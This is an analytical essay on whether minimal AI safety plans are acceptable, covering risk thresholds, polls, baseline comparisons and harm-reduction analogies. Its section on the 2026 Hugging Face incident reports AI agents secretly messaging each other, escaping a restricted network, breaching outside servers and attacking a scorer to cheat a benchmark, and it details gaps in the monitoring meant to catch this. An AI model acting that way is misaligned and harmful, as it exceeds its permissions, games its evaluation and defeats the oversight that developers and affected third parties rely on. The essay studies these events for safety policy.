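In 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, used the story to propose that companies building superintelligence calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper by his group, calls this probability the Compton constant. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He also thinks that a figure several companies had calculated and agreed on would create political pressure for safety rules.

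His group tried to show how such a calculation might work. They studied a scheme in which a weaker, trusted AI system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. To estimate how often supervision would succeed, they had language models of different abilities play against each other in four games, including debates, where a judge has to tell which side is right, and a coding game, where one model hides a flaw and another looks for it. For a system 400 points ahead of the trusted one in general ability (on the Elo scale used to rate chess players), the scheme worked about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games.

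Those results are presumably the source of the 90% figure in the press. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. A failure rate in games doesn't support so strong a claim. The paper says its win probabilities would give a more realistic estimate of losing control only once researchers test the method in more realistic settings. The debate result alone would give about 48%, so the estimate depends heavily on which game resembles supervising a superintelligence.

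The paper also points out that the Compton constant is the risk of a single round of supervision, and developers will go through many rounds. The same point applies to every estimate here. If each new generation of AI systems carries a 1% risk, ten generations carry nearly 10%, whether they take ten years or one. Policy can lower the total by making each generation safer and new generations less frequent.

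The comparison with Trinity is weakest on how the risk is calculated. The bomb's designers had a theory of nuclear reactions from which they could work out whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how an AI system acquires its goals. Publishing the figure would still be useful, since it would show whether a company's staff believed the risk was 1% or 40%, but it would be a judgement rather than a calculation.

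### Surgery on a dying patient

Someone can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the comparison. A limit on reactors makes sense partly because people can get their electricity from somewhere else if the regulator refuses one. But if an operation kills 15% of patients and the untreated disease kills 50%, a surgeon who refused to operate because 15% is far above industrial limits would harm the patient. People who write minimal plans reason in the same way when they compare a plan with the baseline risk. HSE's limits leave some room for this argument because they allow exceptions for exceptional reasons.

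The surgery analogy shows that no fixed number settles whether a plan is worth following, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the risk is acceptable. A surgeon knows from earlier patients how often people die with and without the operation, while plan authors are guessing the risk both with and without their plan. The surgeon also did not cause the disease, whereas AI developers create the danger that their safety measures reduce, even if no single company could end it by stopping.

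Economists can also avoid fixed limits by weighing a risk against its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with a model of an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare. The planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut a 10% risk of immediate extinction to zero. That result assumes that extra consumption loses value fairly slowly as people get richer. If it loses value faster, the planner would prefer not to build the technology or would give up almost everything to avoid the risk. So a 10% risk, which breaches every regulator's limit, also looks terrible when judged only by costs and benefits.

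The main reply to the surgery analogy is that the patient consents. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger and two close family members whether he should try to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline. The story works better against people who want the benefits of AI sooner than against people who write minimal plans, since waiting for the bridge is safe and people who write minimal plans think waiting is not an option. But the driver asks his passengers, while minimal plans would expose billions of people to the risk without asking them.

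Consent is harder to establish for a public than for a patient. Surgeons operate on unconscious people when they can reasonably assume the person would agree. People who live near a reactor did not consent individually; elected governments and regulators decided for them, usually with some public debate. HSE first published its account of nuclear risks in 1988, after a public inquiry, because it thought people ought to have accurate information about industrial risks and how operators control them. For AI, therefore, demanding consent mostly means demanding that a body answerable to the public decide how much risk is tolerable. Anyone relying on presumed consent instead needs to know what people would accept.

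In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear power, estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those others impose on them. He based this on the risks people already tolerated, a method that cannot work for a danger with no track record.

### What risk the public says it would accept

According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 94% of 933 Australians surveyed want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. To cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

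These answers don't imply a single limit. If half of the respondents would refuse a 1% risk, up to half might accept it for a large enough benefit. Spread over ten years, 1% is about 0.1% a year, which is ten times HSE's limit for the public and far more than the risk of a flight. People who say they want aviation-level safety may not have considered what it would rule out. But 15% is far above any risk the survey suggests most people would accept, and the ten-year delay that 80% supported is close to what Plan A proposes. The question about delay, as Noetel reports it, mentions none of the drawbacks that *AI 2040* warns about, such as a rival that cheats.

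Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 depends on which measures are compared. He puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and reports that skilled forecasters see a 2–12% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. A 2% risk over that period is about 1 in 3,700 a year, which is about 8,000 times the risk of one flight, not 4,000. The figure does fit a comparison of yearly deaths. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the yearly toll if five Dreamliners crashed every day, as Noetel pictures. Mixing risk per flight, deaths per year and risk by 2100 can produce almost any ratio, so the survey answers are more useful than the headline figure.

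American polls show similar concern, though respondents weren't asked for a number. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults reported by The Straits Times, 55% said it would be good to slow down AI development and 13% said it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the US in front, and 23% chose the reverse. Advocacy groups find similar majorities. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark leads, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

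However, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question was worded. None of these results show that the public consents to a 15% risk, and they are some evidence that it would refuse. But respondents were mostly choosing between caution and speed, while people who propose minimal plans think both of their options are hasty.

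### Thresholds for AI and the ratings developers use

AI has no equivalent of HSE's limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr's work to argue that society has to agree on a tolerable risk before anyone can call a system safe. The paper also accuses AI companies of filling the gap with thresholds that outsiders cannot verify, which gives their systems "a veneer of safety".

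At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on discussions with people from industry, universities, civil society and government, advises developers to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, because data are scarce and the technology is changing quickly. That is sensible advice for getting started, but it has the same weakness as a minimal plan, since a threshold chosen because it is workable may be far looser than safety requires.

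Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has High and Critical levels for abilities such as hacking, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. These levels are not probabilities, so "High" does not mean a high chance of disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework against a long list of criteria. It praised the Critical threshold for AI that improves itself and gave the framework 34% for turning risk tolerance into working rules. The framework scored 0% both for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk and for justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

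Developers who describe the chance of disaster tend to use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's early 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 rated it very low but not negligible. That may be an honest summary of what the staff believe, but the phrase could describe risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this by attaching a range to each of its terms, and its "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%. A risk of 10% in a decade is about 100 times HSE's limit for the public. A developer's rating may also cover only one model over its months of use, while the 15% covers a whole transition to superintelligence. Several models in a row could each deserve a rating of "low" and still add up to a large total risk.

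## Judging a plan against what would happen without it

Like the surgeon, people who write minimal plans compare them with the alternative, so their defence is only as good as their prediction of what developers would do without the plan.

### The argument and its versions

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI powerful enough to take over may arrive within a few years.
2. Developers will build it whether or not anyone can show that it is safe.
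3. Few developers have published a detailed plan for handling it.
4. So a plan that lowers the risk somewhat is worth having, even if the remaining risk is terrible.

The first step doesn't require confidence that AI will advance quickly. Hobbhahn thought AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, but he asked people who expected it to take longer only to give his timeline a chance of, say, more than 10%. That is enough to justify having a plan, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

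Hobbhahn wrote his post partly because he was worried that so few detailed plans were public. He thought AI had become capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". He welcomed the safety policies that companies had published but found them too vague. His argument is about what a developer owes everyone else, and it could also imply that a company that cannot come up with a credible plan should stop. Hobbhahn set that option aside by assuming that the race would continue.

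Clymer called his proposal "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world". He concedes the danger but defends the plan on the grounds that a responsible developer cannot make its competitors careful just by being careful itself. This defence fails if that developer has a safer option.

In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky avoids the word "plan" because it suggests people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. He thinks even a poor effort has some chance of working, so he looks for measures that each help a little if they go a little well, even if people neglect the others. One example is a voluntary standard under which companies would not scale up an AI system that could copy itself across the internet unless they had strong evidence of security and alignment. Companies could find ways round it, but they might then face bad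 press and unhappy staff, and governments that later decided to regulate AI might copy the standard.

Karnofsky's argument depends less on good execution than Hobbhahn's. Hobbhahn argues that catastrophe is the default unless developers meet two conditions, so meeting only one may achieve little. Each of Karnofsky's measures can help on its own, although that is no reason to think that together they would be enough. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns a lot of equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which matters because one of his four kinds of useful work is running a careful AI company.

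Weak measures may also delay the danger less than they seem to. In a comment that Karnofsky quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that the effective computing power available for AI grows fourfold or more each year, so a developer who ignores a standard and has a sixteenth of the resources could create the same danger within one or two years. At that rate, halving the whole industry's resources would delay the danger by about six months. Shulman thinks those months could matter for alignment research, but he doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

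### Whether developers lack plans

Some evidence supports the third step. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on "existential safety", among other things. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F. Half a year earlier, Kulp (2025) reported that many companies were explicitly pursuing superintelligence without a plan for it.

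The grades are a rough guide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers relied mostly on public information and that four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey. A company could have a detailed plan and keep it private. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge.

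The largest developers have published more since Hobbhahn complained. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal is closer to a set of rules for training than a plan for a handoff, but an author can no longer say that a company like OpenAI has published almost nothing.

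### Which alternative to compare with

The benefit of a plan depends on what it replaces. Suppose that if a company carried out a certain minimal plan, there would still be a 35% chance of AI takeover. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What would happen otherwise | Risk of takeover | Effect of choosing the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company takes no safety measures | 60% | 25 points lower |
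| The company continues its current practice | 45% | 10 points lower |
| Governments enforce a halt | 10% | 25 points higher |

It is nearly always wrong to compare a plan with having no safety measures, because every leading developer has some. An employee deciding whether to push for the plan should compare it with the company's current practice. A government that could enforce a halt should compare the plan with a halt, but a company's safety team can't order one. This causes a problem when a plan is published, because its readers can include officials who have options the author left out.

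So an author can reasonably tell a company that the plan is better than its current practice, but can't use the same figure to tell a government that the plan is good enough. Publishing the plan might also make a halt less likely, and it takes a separate calculation to find how large that effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit.

A plan for one company also leaves out its rivals. A commenter under Hobbhahn's post noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1, and asked how making one system safe would prevent somebody else from building an unsafe one. Suppose two companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a takeover. The total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If one adopts a plan that halves its own risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

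### Objections in the comments on Hobbhahn's post

One commenter liked most of Hobbhahn's plan but thought he had exaggerated how bad things would be without it. Hobbhahn had written that leaving out any measure in his first layer would very likely lead to catastrophe. The commenter imagined a company whose first research-accelerating AI system reasons in plain language. The company monitors that reasoning closely but leaves out a second line of defence that Hobbhahn also listed as essential. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim implies that catastrophe is very likely in this case too. The commenter thought the company would very likely keep that system from scheming, though something could still go wrong later. The commenter also thought the measures might well be worth taking, since they could reduce the risk without being strictly necessary.

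Hobbhahn accepted this. He said a more accurate claim would be that without the measures the risk would clearly exceed what he, or humanity, should accept, and that this level was well below certainty.

The correction matters because exaggerating the baseline risk makes the plan look more effective than it is. A plan that leaves a 40% risk has lowered the risk by 55 percentage points if the baseline is 95%, but by only 10 points if the baseline is 50%. Under the new wording, the risk might also still exceed Hobbhahn's limit even if a company took all his measures, since he thinks they are nowhere near sufficient.

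Another commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time, and so leaves out work that would make the US government more likely to act, or to act well. They suggested showing officials demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, explaining misalignment to them, and working out what trailing companies should do if one developer gets too far ahead to catch. The commenter found the assumption plausible but thought nobody could be sure of it, since few people had expected ChatGPT to draw so much government attention. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a similar plan built around governments.

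Events since then have supported the commenter's uncertainty. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments under a White House accord with AI companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asks governments to help slow development enough for safety to keep up. None of this has ended the race, but an author who now assumes that governments will stay out needs to argue for that assumption.

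### Whether predicting a race encourages one

Since fear of rivals drives companies to race, predicting that everyone will race could help bring that about. The effect depends on whether a company would wait if it trusted its rivals to wait too.

Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both wait, 8 if it races while the rival waits, 4 if both race, and 0 if it waits while the rival races. If *q* is the chance it gives to the rival waiting, then waiting is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A widely believed forecast that lowered the company's estimate from 70% to 60% would change its decision from waiting to racing. But if racing while the rival waits were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would race whatever it believed, and the forecast would do no harm.

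Karnofsky's view is closer to the second case. He concedes that the world seems worse if many people who worry about AI risk help build AI than if few do. But he thinks most of the people pushing AI forward hardly believe in the danger, so their decisions don't depend on what worried people do or predict.

That was in 2023, and some developers now describe a situation closer to the first case. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, then cited the disadvantage of falling behind as a reason for common standards. Its leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. A company that meant to race regardless might say the same, so the statement is weak evidence about its motives. It at least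 suggests that confident predictions of an unstoppable race could matter to the people making these decisions.

A forum post probably influences developers much less than a rival's latest model does. An author can still avoid most of the danger by writing "if developers race" instead of "developers will race", as Hobbhahn mostly did.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks looked for help elsewhere. They were on a restricted network and had no permission to communicate with one another, but they left messages in an internal service for downloading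 software. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to investigate. The two organisations found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had already found a way to produce answers without properly solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it.

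OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.
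- The company left off protections that its customers' models have. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the main attack.

The most useful fact for judging a minimal plan is that the monitoring software existed but wasn't running. Eighteen months earlier, Hobbhahn had put monitoring in the essential layer of his plan and said that risky internal uses should be monitored before ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's practice was therefore much better than having no safeguards, but it fell short of his minimum. Closing some of that gap would have been easy compared with delaying a model, which supports the defenders' claim that modest measures can reduce risk.

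The incident also counts against them. Minimal plans had been public since 2023, so the incident shows what a leading developer does when such plans exist but nobody enforces them, not what would happen if they had never existed.

The incident is weak evidence about the chance of a takeover. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted lasting control over people. OpenAI had also deliberately weakened its safeguards to test how well the models could hack, so the incident isn't a fair sample of how they behave in ordinary use. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from this case. The monitoring might do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour or a system that did not write down its intentions.

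One company's mistakes also can't establish how the whole industry behaves, but OpenAI's problem was not unique. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. California and OpenAI still disagree about how careless the company was. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving the company's agents. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the breach a complete mistake but rejected the lawsuit's description of it, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

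### Whether a plan changes what developers do

A plan that lists only what a company already does offers no improvement over its current practice. It might still discourage the company from dropping those measures later, which is a real possibility given that Axios reported in July 2026 that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges.

It is hard to tell how much credit a plan deserves for a safety measure such as monitoring. OpenAI adopted a measure that Hobbhahn recommended, but it might have done so without him, since he guessed in early 2025 that some companies were already using simple monitors against misuse. The breach clearly did change OpenAI's practice. The company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

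Despite the new precautions, a model in training got past the network restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both delays are shorter than the three months Hobbhahn's hypothetical company would accept. The claim that developers will go ahead anyway therefore holds up so far, as long as it allows for pauses of a few weeks.

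A plan may matter most after a scare, when a company wants to act and has to decide how. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will assess its safety work. One is Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, which will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This check is close to one of the two minimum conditions in Hobbhahn's plan. Influence might also come from inside a company without a scare, as with Shlegeris's ten worried employees.

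A company decides how much of a safety plan to adopt. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of one safety research group complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. So an author should estimate the effect of the version a company is likely to carry out.

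### Sound arguments and excuses

A comparison with the baseline is more convincing when its author does most of the following:

- Describes the alternative in enough detail for others to check it. "The company monitors its training runs but not its hacking tests" is much more useful than "the company will race".
- Counts only the measures that the company would not otherwise take, and allows for it carrying them out badly.
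- Shows that the plan would still help if the baseline risk were much lower than the author thinks. Better monitoring passes this test, whereas letting AI systems take over safety research may be worth the danger only if the alternative is dreadful.
- Says when the plan stops applying, for example if governments agree to inspect one another's data centres.

Judging a plan against what would happen without it is an excuse if the person making the argument could change what would happen and chooses not to. An outside researcher who says that OpenAI will go ahead anyway is predicting what others will do. OpenAI's leaders control that choice, so when they say it, they are announcing a decision. They can fairly say that stopping alone would not stop their rivals, but they still decide whether OpenAI takes part in the race.

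Another bad sign is comparing a plan with only the worst alternative. At the event where Altman discussed the lawsuit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended releasing systems in stages. He compared it with keeping a system away from the real world until it was finished and then switching it on, which he called the scariest world possible. He may well be right that releasing in stages is safer, but he left out other options, such as building more slowly or not building the most dangerous systems at all.

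Some arguments would justify any plan at any time, because someone can always imagine a more reckless developer. Karnofsky noticed that AI companies can use a version of this argument until their systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity. They can always say that moving as fast as possible now will give them the influence to do good later. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should be able to name a level of risk, or an event, that would make them stop.

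## Using public-health harm reduction as a test

Health workers have long argued that some people will inject drugs whatever the law says, so they hand out clean needles even if they would rather nobody injected. This approach, called harm reduction, makes a dangerous activity less harmful without first requiring that it stop. Researchers have spent decades studying whether it works and whether it encourages the activity it makes safer. Their findings offer a way to test the case for minimal plans.

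### The measures and the conditions that justify them

Four measures come up most often:

- Needle exchange gives people who inject drugs sterile needles and syringes, so that they don't share them and pass on HIV or hepatitis.
- Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose. Take-home programmes give it to drug users and the people around them.
- Supervised consumption rooms let people use their own drugs while staff watch for overdoses.
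- Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is antiviral medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it.

Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2021) describes the approach as being for people "unable or unwilling to stop". It says harm reduction should work alongside prevention and treatment, and treats abstinence as a desirable goal that is hard to reach. Similarly, *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter by a US expert committee in a National Academies report on tobacco, argues that smoking does the least damage if nobody starts and every smoker quits, but that since many smokers won't quit, it makes sense to reduce the harm from continued smoking.

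Taken together, these accounts justify a measure if four things are true:

1. People will continue the activity despite serious efforts to stop them.
2. The measure makes the activity less harmful.
3. The measure does not lead to so much more of the activity that the gain disappears.
4. The measure does not get in the way of prevention or treatment.

The committee used a formula from the drug policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter to check whether the gain survives:

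total harm = harm per use × uses per person × number of people

If a measure makes each use 60% less harmful and people respond with 20% more use, total harm falls to 48% of what it was (0.4 × 1.2). Use would have to rise to 2.5 times its original level to cancel the benefit. So evidence that a measure encourages an activity is not enough to condemn the measure unless the increase is large.

Economists call this response offsetting behaviour, or risk compensation. People may do a safer activity more often, or less carefully.

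### Needle exchange

Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, reviewed 13 systematic reviews covering 133 studies. They concluded that the programmes reduce HIV transmission and risky habits such as sharing needles, but the results for hepatitis C were mixed. Programmes did more good when they reached a large share of drug users and came with other services.

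The evidence is less solid than that conclusion suggests. Only two of the 13 reviews had a low risk of bias, and reviewers rated most of the underlying studies as weak. Only four of the 200 study entries were randomised trials, counting a study once for each review that used it. Most of the others followed groups of drug users, compared infected people with uninfected ones, or looked at infection rates before and after a programme opened. People who turn up for clean needles may differ from those who don't, so these designs can overstate or understate a programme's effect.

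A later overview, *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, reports similar results. Of the 14 reviews of needle exchange it covered, ten were at least partly positive, three were inconclusive and one found no significant benefit.

Researchers have found little sign that the programmes increase drug use. The National Academies chapter quotes a 1995 panel that found no credible evidence of an increase, although the panel relied on drug users' own reports. The committee was more confident about existing users than about whether the programmes lead new people to start. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, says without qualification that harm reduction does not increase drug use.

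### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone has divided researchers more than needle exchange. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) compared American states that widened access to the drug at different times. The two economists expected two effects that could increase opioid abuse: users might take more risks because an overdose was less likely to kill them, and people saved by naloxone would survive to use opioids again.

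An earlier version of Doleac and Mukherjee's paper found that wider naloxone access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, with no overall fall in deaths and a 14% rise in deaths in the Midwest. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), still finds no measurable net fall in deaths, but concludes more mildly that naloxone has a clear role, though it may achieve little without other measures.

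Other studies of similar laws found the opposite. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, which covers 1999 to 2014, opioid deaths were 9–11% lower after a state adopted such a law. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* puts the reduction across such studies at 9–14%. However, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links several policies, including naloxone laws, to more deaths from heroin, cocaine and synthetic opioids.

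All of these studies have difficulty isolating the effect of naloxone laws. States may pass a law because deaths are already rising, and the supply of stronger drugs may change at the same time. A rise in emergency visits is also ambiguous, because someone who survives one overdose can have another. These repeat overdoses would make naloxone look harmful even if no user had become more reckless.

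Studies of drug users give more direct evidence about recklessness, and most of it favours naloxone. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, a review, found no clear sign of riskier use among people who take heroin. The reviewers think this is because naloxone brings on withdrawal, which users very much want to avoid. The ten drug users interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* said much the same and tended to be more careful when naloxone was around, though the sample is too small to settle the question. An expert panel, reported in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws*, expected laws that work through pharmacies to reduce deaths only modestly. Naloxone probably saves lives without much offsetting behaviour, but the state-level studies can't rule out a large offset in some places.

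### Condoms and HIV medication

Offsetting behaviour is easier to find among people who take PrEP. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two reviews. One covered 18 studies and found no link between PrEP and riskier sex. The other covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men, most of which found an increase in sex without condoms.

The difference probably comes from study design. Most of the 18 were randomised trials in which participants knew they might be taking a placebo, so they had good reason to keep using condoms. In the other 16, everyone knew they had the real drug. Those 16 are therefore a better guide to ordinary life, although participants might also have changed their habits for other reasons.

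The rest of the evidence is also mixed. In *Low use of condom and high STI incidence*, a study of 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic, condom use fell over two years while the number of partners and recreational drug use stayed the same. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, found that it rose. According to *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers*, condom use among men who have sex with men falls mainly among those already taking risks.

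None of this weakens PrEP's protection against HIV much. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, puts the medication's effectiveness above 99%, so users would need about a hundred times as much exposure to cancel the benefit. But PrEP does nothing against gonorrhoea or syphilis. Such infections rose while PrEP use was spreading, though according to the study it is unclear whether PrEP caused the rise. A measure can therefore reduce the harm it targets and still leave people more exposed to another.

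### Peltzman and car safety

The best-known claim about offsetting behaviour concerns cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes how the US government in the 1960s required seat belts, padded instrument panels, better windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths with an estimate of how many there would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. According to Robertson (1977), *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman believed that extra deaths outside the car had cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

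Later researchers mostly agreed that drivers respond, but found a much smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. The National Academies committee cites a 1993 study by Chirinko and Harper, which estimated that air bags cut road deaths by 13.8–26.1%, even though pedestrian and cyclist deaths increased. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the government claimed, but found no significant evidence that drivers compensated for them.

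Peltzman has since called his own study "a primitive piece of work" in Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still thinks every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the remaining argument is about how much.

Racing drivers seem to offset the entire benefit of safer cars by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973, when cars became safer but the number of driver casualties did not change on average.

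### How much of the gain people give back

| Measure | What people did differently | How much of the gain they lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needle exchange | No increase in drug use found | None found |
| Naloxone laws | Disputed | Somewhere between none and all; more than all in one estimate for the Midwest |
| PrEP | Many men used condoms less | Very little for HIV; other infections may have risen |
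| Car safety rules | Some drivers took more risks | Part in most later studies |
| Safer Formula One cars | Drivers became more reckless | All |

Two patterns in these results matter for AI. People lose more of a safety gain to extra risk-taking when the risks get them something they badly want. A racing driver who goes faster may win the race, while a commuter saves only a few minutes. People also respond less to protection they can't see, or that only limits the damage after an accident. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, whom the committee quotes, reported no measurable response in those cases. Some Scottish pubs switched to glasses that crumble when they break, which made fights less bloody, and customers seem unlikely to have fought more as a result.

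### Whether AI developers would do the same

An AI developer in a race has more in common with the Formula One driver than with the commuter. Phil Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows how far the logic could go. In his model, outside researchers do an amount of safety work *S*, and a company then chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, *C*. The chance that the world survives is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls as capability increases and rises as safety work increases. A catastrophe is worth nothing to the company. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the new AI. The company therefore picks the *C* that gives the highest value of

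(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

The answer is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is below *k*. The table shows the results for *k* = 1. The last column is for the case where capability above 3 brings no further benefit.

| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability stops at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
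| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

Without a limit on capability, every increase in safety work lowers the chance of survival once the company starts to deploy. With a limit, safety work first raises the danger and then reduces it. Trammell gives aircraft as a real example. Hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes because more people flew, and later ones made each flight much safer.

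Overconfidence makes survival less likely in the model. If the company believes researchers have done 8 units of safety work when they have done only 4, it chooses a capability of 7, and the chance of survival drops from 47% to 17%. An author who oversells a minimal plan could do this kind of damage, so Hobbhahn's warning that his own list was nowhere near sufficient is itself a safety measure.

The model isn't evidence that developers behave this way. It leaves out rivals and the company's own safety work, and Trammell takes no view on how large the effect is for AI. The strongest objection, from a commenter on his post, is that offsetting requires restraint. If companies are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety work, so it simply helps. Trammell thought there was little restraint at the time, but expected more if future systems promised enormous benefits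 along with large risks.

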